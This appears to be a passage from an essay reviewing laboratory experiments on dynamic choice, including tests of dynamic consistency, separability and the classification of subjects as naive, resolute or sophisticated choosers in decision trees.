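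In *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000), each subject made a single choice, for prizes of up to $40. Of the 50 subjects who chose in isolation, 38% gambled, compared with 57% of the 51 who planned their choice in advance. Planned choices differed significantly from final ones, which violates timing independence. Final choices did not differ significantly from isolated ones, which is consistent with separability.

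Busemeyer and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 208 students, in which the same people made all three kinds of choice. At each of four early nodes, a subject could stop and collect 4 cents or pay 1 cent for an 84% chance of going on. Someone who never stopped had a 50% chance of reaching the last node. In the first four experiments, subjects at the last node chose between a guaranteed 50 cents and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1.20 and having to do 10 to 50 addition problems. In the fifth, they chose between a guaranteed sum of $7 to $11 and a gamble with equal chances of paying more or less than that sum. Subjects earned about $8 for a 90-minute session.

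| Experiments | Subjects | Gambled when planning | Gambled at the final node | Gambled in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue University (two) | 40 and 40 | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana University (two) | 42 and 37 | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, larger sums (one) | 49 | 61% | 50% | 44% |

In every row, the final choices are closer to the isolated ones than to the plans. People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Busemeyer and colleagues measured how often this happened as a baseline. Subjects switched between planned and final choices about 8 percentage points more often than the baseline, but between isolated and final choices only 1 point more often, so their choices violated dynamic consistency but not separability. Busemeyer and colleagues favour the explanation that a possible loss usually gains weight faster than a possible win as the outcome gets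 closer. A simple preference for earlier rewards can't explain the result in the fifth experiment, because everyone there received their money at the end of the session.

This is weaker evidence against resoluteness than it looks. In most of these comparisons, the computer carried out the plan on one trial, and the final choice came from a different trial on which subjects were not asked for a plan. In the 1998 experiment, no subject made more than one choice, so none had a plan to abandon. People who keep every plan they make, but plan only when asked, could produce the same figures.

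Two of the five experiments also included a more direct test. Subjects stated a plan, moved up the tree, and chose again at the last node, knowing that the computer would pick at random which of the two answers counted. At Purdue, 23% of the final choices differed from the plan, compared with 22% when subjects stated a plan twice. At Indiana, the figures were 27% and 19%. Subjects usually did what they had planned, even though nothing forced them to. This mildly supports McClennen, although subjects may have remembered their first answer and repeated it without feeling bound by it.

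### Does the past change the choice?

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer designed their main experiment as a hard test of separability. Each of 377 subjects faced one real problem, which ended in a choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. One group made this choice straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the task with nothing. A third group first had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, without hitting the single losing square. Subjects in the second and third groups each had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

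| History | Subjects who reached the choice | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 56% |
| Survived one large risk | 50 | 48% |
| Survived six smaller risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are well within what chance would produce. Machina's formula implies that survivors should still count the risk they have borne, and so choose as if comparing a 25% chance of £8 with a 20% chance of £14. In the hypothetical questions with similarly reduced chances, 88% of subjects gambled, but only half of the survivors did. A small effect of past risk could go undetected in groups of this size, but one that large probably would not.

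In the hypothetical questions, 55% of the subjects violated expected utility theory, always in the direction of the common-ratio effect. The subjects also didn't seem to think about the past. When asked to explain their choices, only 4 of the 144 mentioned it, one of whom doubted that they were "lucky enough to get it right twice". The experiment provides less evidence about McClennen's theory than about Machina's, because nobody asked the subjects to adopt a plan before they picked their squares.

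Experiments with unknown probabilities give similar results. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had people bet on draws from an urn with three colours before and after a signal, much as in Siniscalchi's example. Most subjects who were indifferent to unknown odds satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which here means separability. Most of those who disliked unknown odds satisfied consequentialism.

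A more recent experiment found the opposite. In *Consequential inconsistency in dynamic decision making*, Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024) offered people a choice between a sure reward and a gamble with the same expected value. Only those who gambled faced a second such choice. At second nodes with the same possible futures, people took more risks after a good result than after a bad one. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of subjects, the stakes or the effect size.

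The two findings may be compatible. The squares experiment compared lucky people with people who had no history, while Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling compared the lucky with the unlucky. Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling also used options with equal expected values, so a slight influence could change the choice.

Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling consider two explanations. One is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance evens out in the short run. In its usual form, however, this belief would make people expect a bad result after a good one, and so gamble less. The other is a shift in the reference point, the level from which a person counts gains and losses. Both explanations complicate the verdict on separability because, under either one, two nodes that are identical in the experimenter's tree differ for the subject. A subject who thinks a win is due assigns different probabilities to the subtree, and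 one who counts from a different reference point values its end points differently.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even harder to interpret. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* take different risks depending on their earlier luck, but as Cubitt and colleagues point out, lucky and unlucky contestants also face different prizes and offers. Similarly, people are more willing to spend a final million on a project that has already cost them nine million than to spend one million finishing someone else's. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that this does not violate separability, because the total cost is ten million in the first case and one million in the second.

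### Sorting people into types

John Hey and several co-authors have tried to find out whether each subject is naive, resolute or sophisticated. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito 2007) uses trees of the same shape as McClennen's example with the swapped ticket. In one, a subject could settle at the start for a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1. Otherwise she had a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. The three types behave differently if they would take the £30 when offered that choice in isolation, but at the start prefer the plan of going on and gambling for the £50. Naive subjects then go on and take the £30, resolute subjects go on and gamble, and sophisticated subjects settle at the start.

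Hey and Lotito had fifty students at the University of York play 12 trees, with prizes of up to £150. The students also bid, in groups of five, for the right to play each tree. In each group, the highest bidder on one tree played it for real and paid the second-highest bid, out of a £20 fee or their own pocket. The bids help identify the sophisticated subjects but, as in Siniscalchi's urn example, only the later choice separates the naive from the resolute. To observe those later choices, Hey and Lotito fixed the supposedly random moves, and they admit, to "our shame", that this was a deception.

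They fitted a model of each type to each subject's 12 bids and 12 sets of decisions, and chose the one that fitted best. They classified 25 subjects as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. The labels mean little for subjects who maximise expected utility. Among the 28 who clearly did not, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

Some of the labels are only slightly more probable than the alternatives. For one subject whom Hey and Lotito classify as naive, their formula gives probabilities of about 34% for naive, 33% for resolute and 33% for sophisticated.

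A design by Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, shows why expected utility maximisers are impossible to classify. A subject divides €40 between Left and Right, a random move selects one side, and the subject divides the money on that side between Left and Right again. A second random move determines which part she could keep. With the utility function that Hey and Panaccione assume, an expected utility maximiser plans to put

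mᵢ = 40 · pᵢʳ / Σ pⱼʳ

on each of the four final results, where pᵢ is the probability of result i and r reflects her attitude to risk.

Suppose r = 1, and Left has a 60% chance at the first stage and, if it comes up, a 70% chance at the second. A chooser puts €24 on Left, planning to divide it 70 to 30 at the second stage, into €16.80 and €7.20. If Left comes up and she considers the €24 afresh, she divides it the same way. Naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers would all do this. Hey and Panaccione acknowledge that someone who has no plan and always divides money in proportion to the chances would do it too.

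They used 27 such problems and added a fourth type, the myopic chooser, who treats each decision as the last. In the published version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), they classify most subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive or myopic.

In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with 35 problems in which subjects had to estimate the chances from a display of flickering coloured squares. They paid 58 students an average of €7 and had another 58 choose without pay.

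| Type | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |
| Resolute | 36% | 24% |
| Sophisticated | 2% | 0% |
| Expected utility | 57% | 67% |

Caferra and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents whose types they knew. It correctly classified every myopic agent, but only 68% of the resolute agents, 60% of the sophisticated agents and 50% of the expected utility maximisers. It labelled 38% of the expected utility maximisers as resolute, slightly more than the share of resolute people among the paid subjects.

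The published estimates raise another doubt. In this model, an expected utility maximiser is a resolute chooser for whom ambiguity makes no difference, so the resolute version should fit every subject at least about as well as the expected utility version does. For many subjects it fits far worse, and their estimated parameters are nearly identical. The fitting program may have stayed at its starting values, so the percentages deserve little weight.

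Other work on ambiguity reverses the ranking. Georgalos finds that most subjects who aren't neutral towards ambiguity are sophisticated, a few are naive and very few are resolute. The proportions evidently depend on the task and the method of analysis. *Models of planning in dynamic decision making* (Hotaling, Kellen and Deng, 2024) also finds groups of people who plan to different degrees, but reports that different ways of modelling these groups support conflicting conclusions.

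### What a kept plan is evidence of

Knowing what subjects had planned would help, but the obvious ways of finding out interfere with the result. Hey and Lotito explain that asking people for a plan may prompt them to make one, and that they have no reason to answer honestly unless the plan binds them. But a binding plan turns the problem into one of precommitment.

A subject who states a plan and keeps it may still not be resolute in McClennen's sense. She may be repeating her earlier choice out of inertia, or a reference point formed at the start may still affect how she sees the gamble. She may be one of Machina's agents, who still prefer the planned option when they reach the node, or she may dislike breaking resolutions so much that keeping this one is her best option. McClennen's chooser gambles even though she would have taken the £30 if she had faced the choice afresh. Offering the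 choice in isolation can reveal that preference, but not why she gambled despite it.

Critics doubt that resolute choice is feasible, saying that people who attempt it will end up acting like naive choosers. Some of Hey and Lotito's subjects probably did, but 12 of the 28 were resolute, which suggests that others carried out their plans with no friend to hold them to it. Hey and Lotito had expected this to be hard, and suspect that having 15 minutes to study and practise each set of four trees helped. That explanation fits McClennen's view that resoluteness takes deliberation, but none of these studies tested it by varying the time.

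The experiments do not settle whether it is rational to keep such a plan. Hammond knows that many people have the usual Allais preferences and still considers them mistaken, and he could think the same of 12 resolute students. McClennen could dismiss the evidence that most people's choices respect separability, since on his account those people often end up worse off as a result.

None of these experiments includes a predictor, either. The computer set the chance of reaching the last node independently of what the subject would do there, so a subject who kept a plan was in the position of the woman with the Allais ticket, not the traveller whose driver can predict what he will do.
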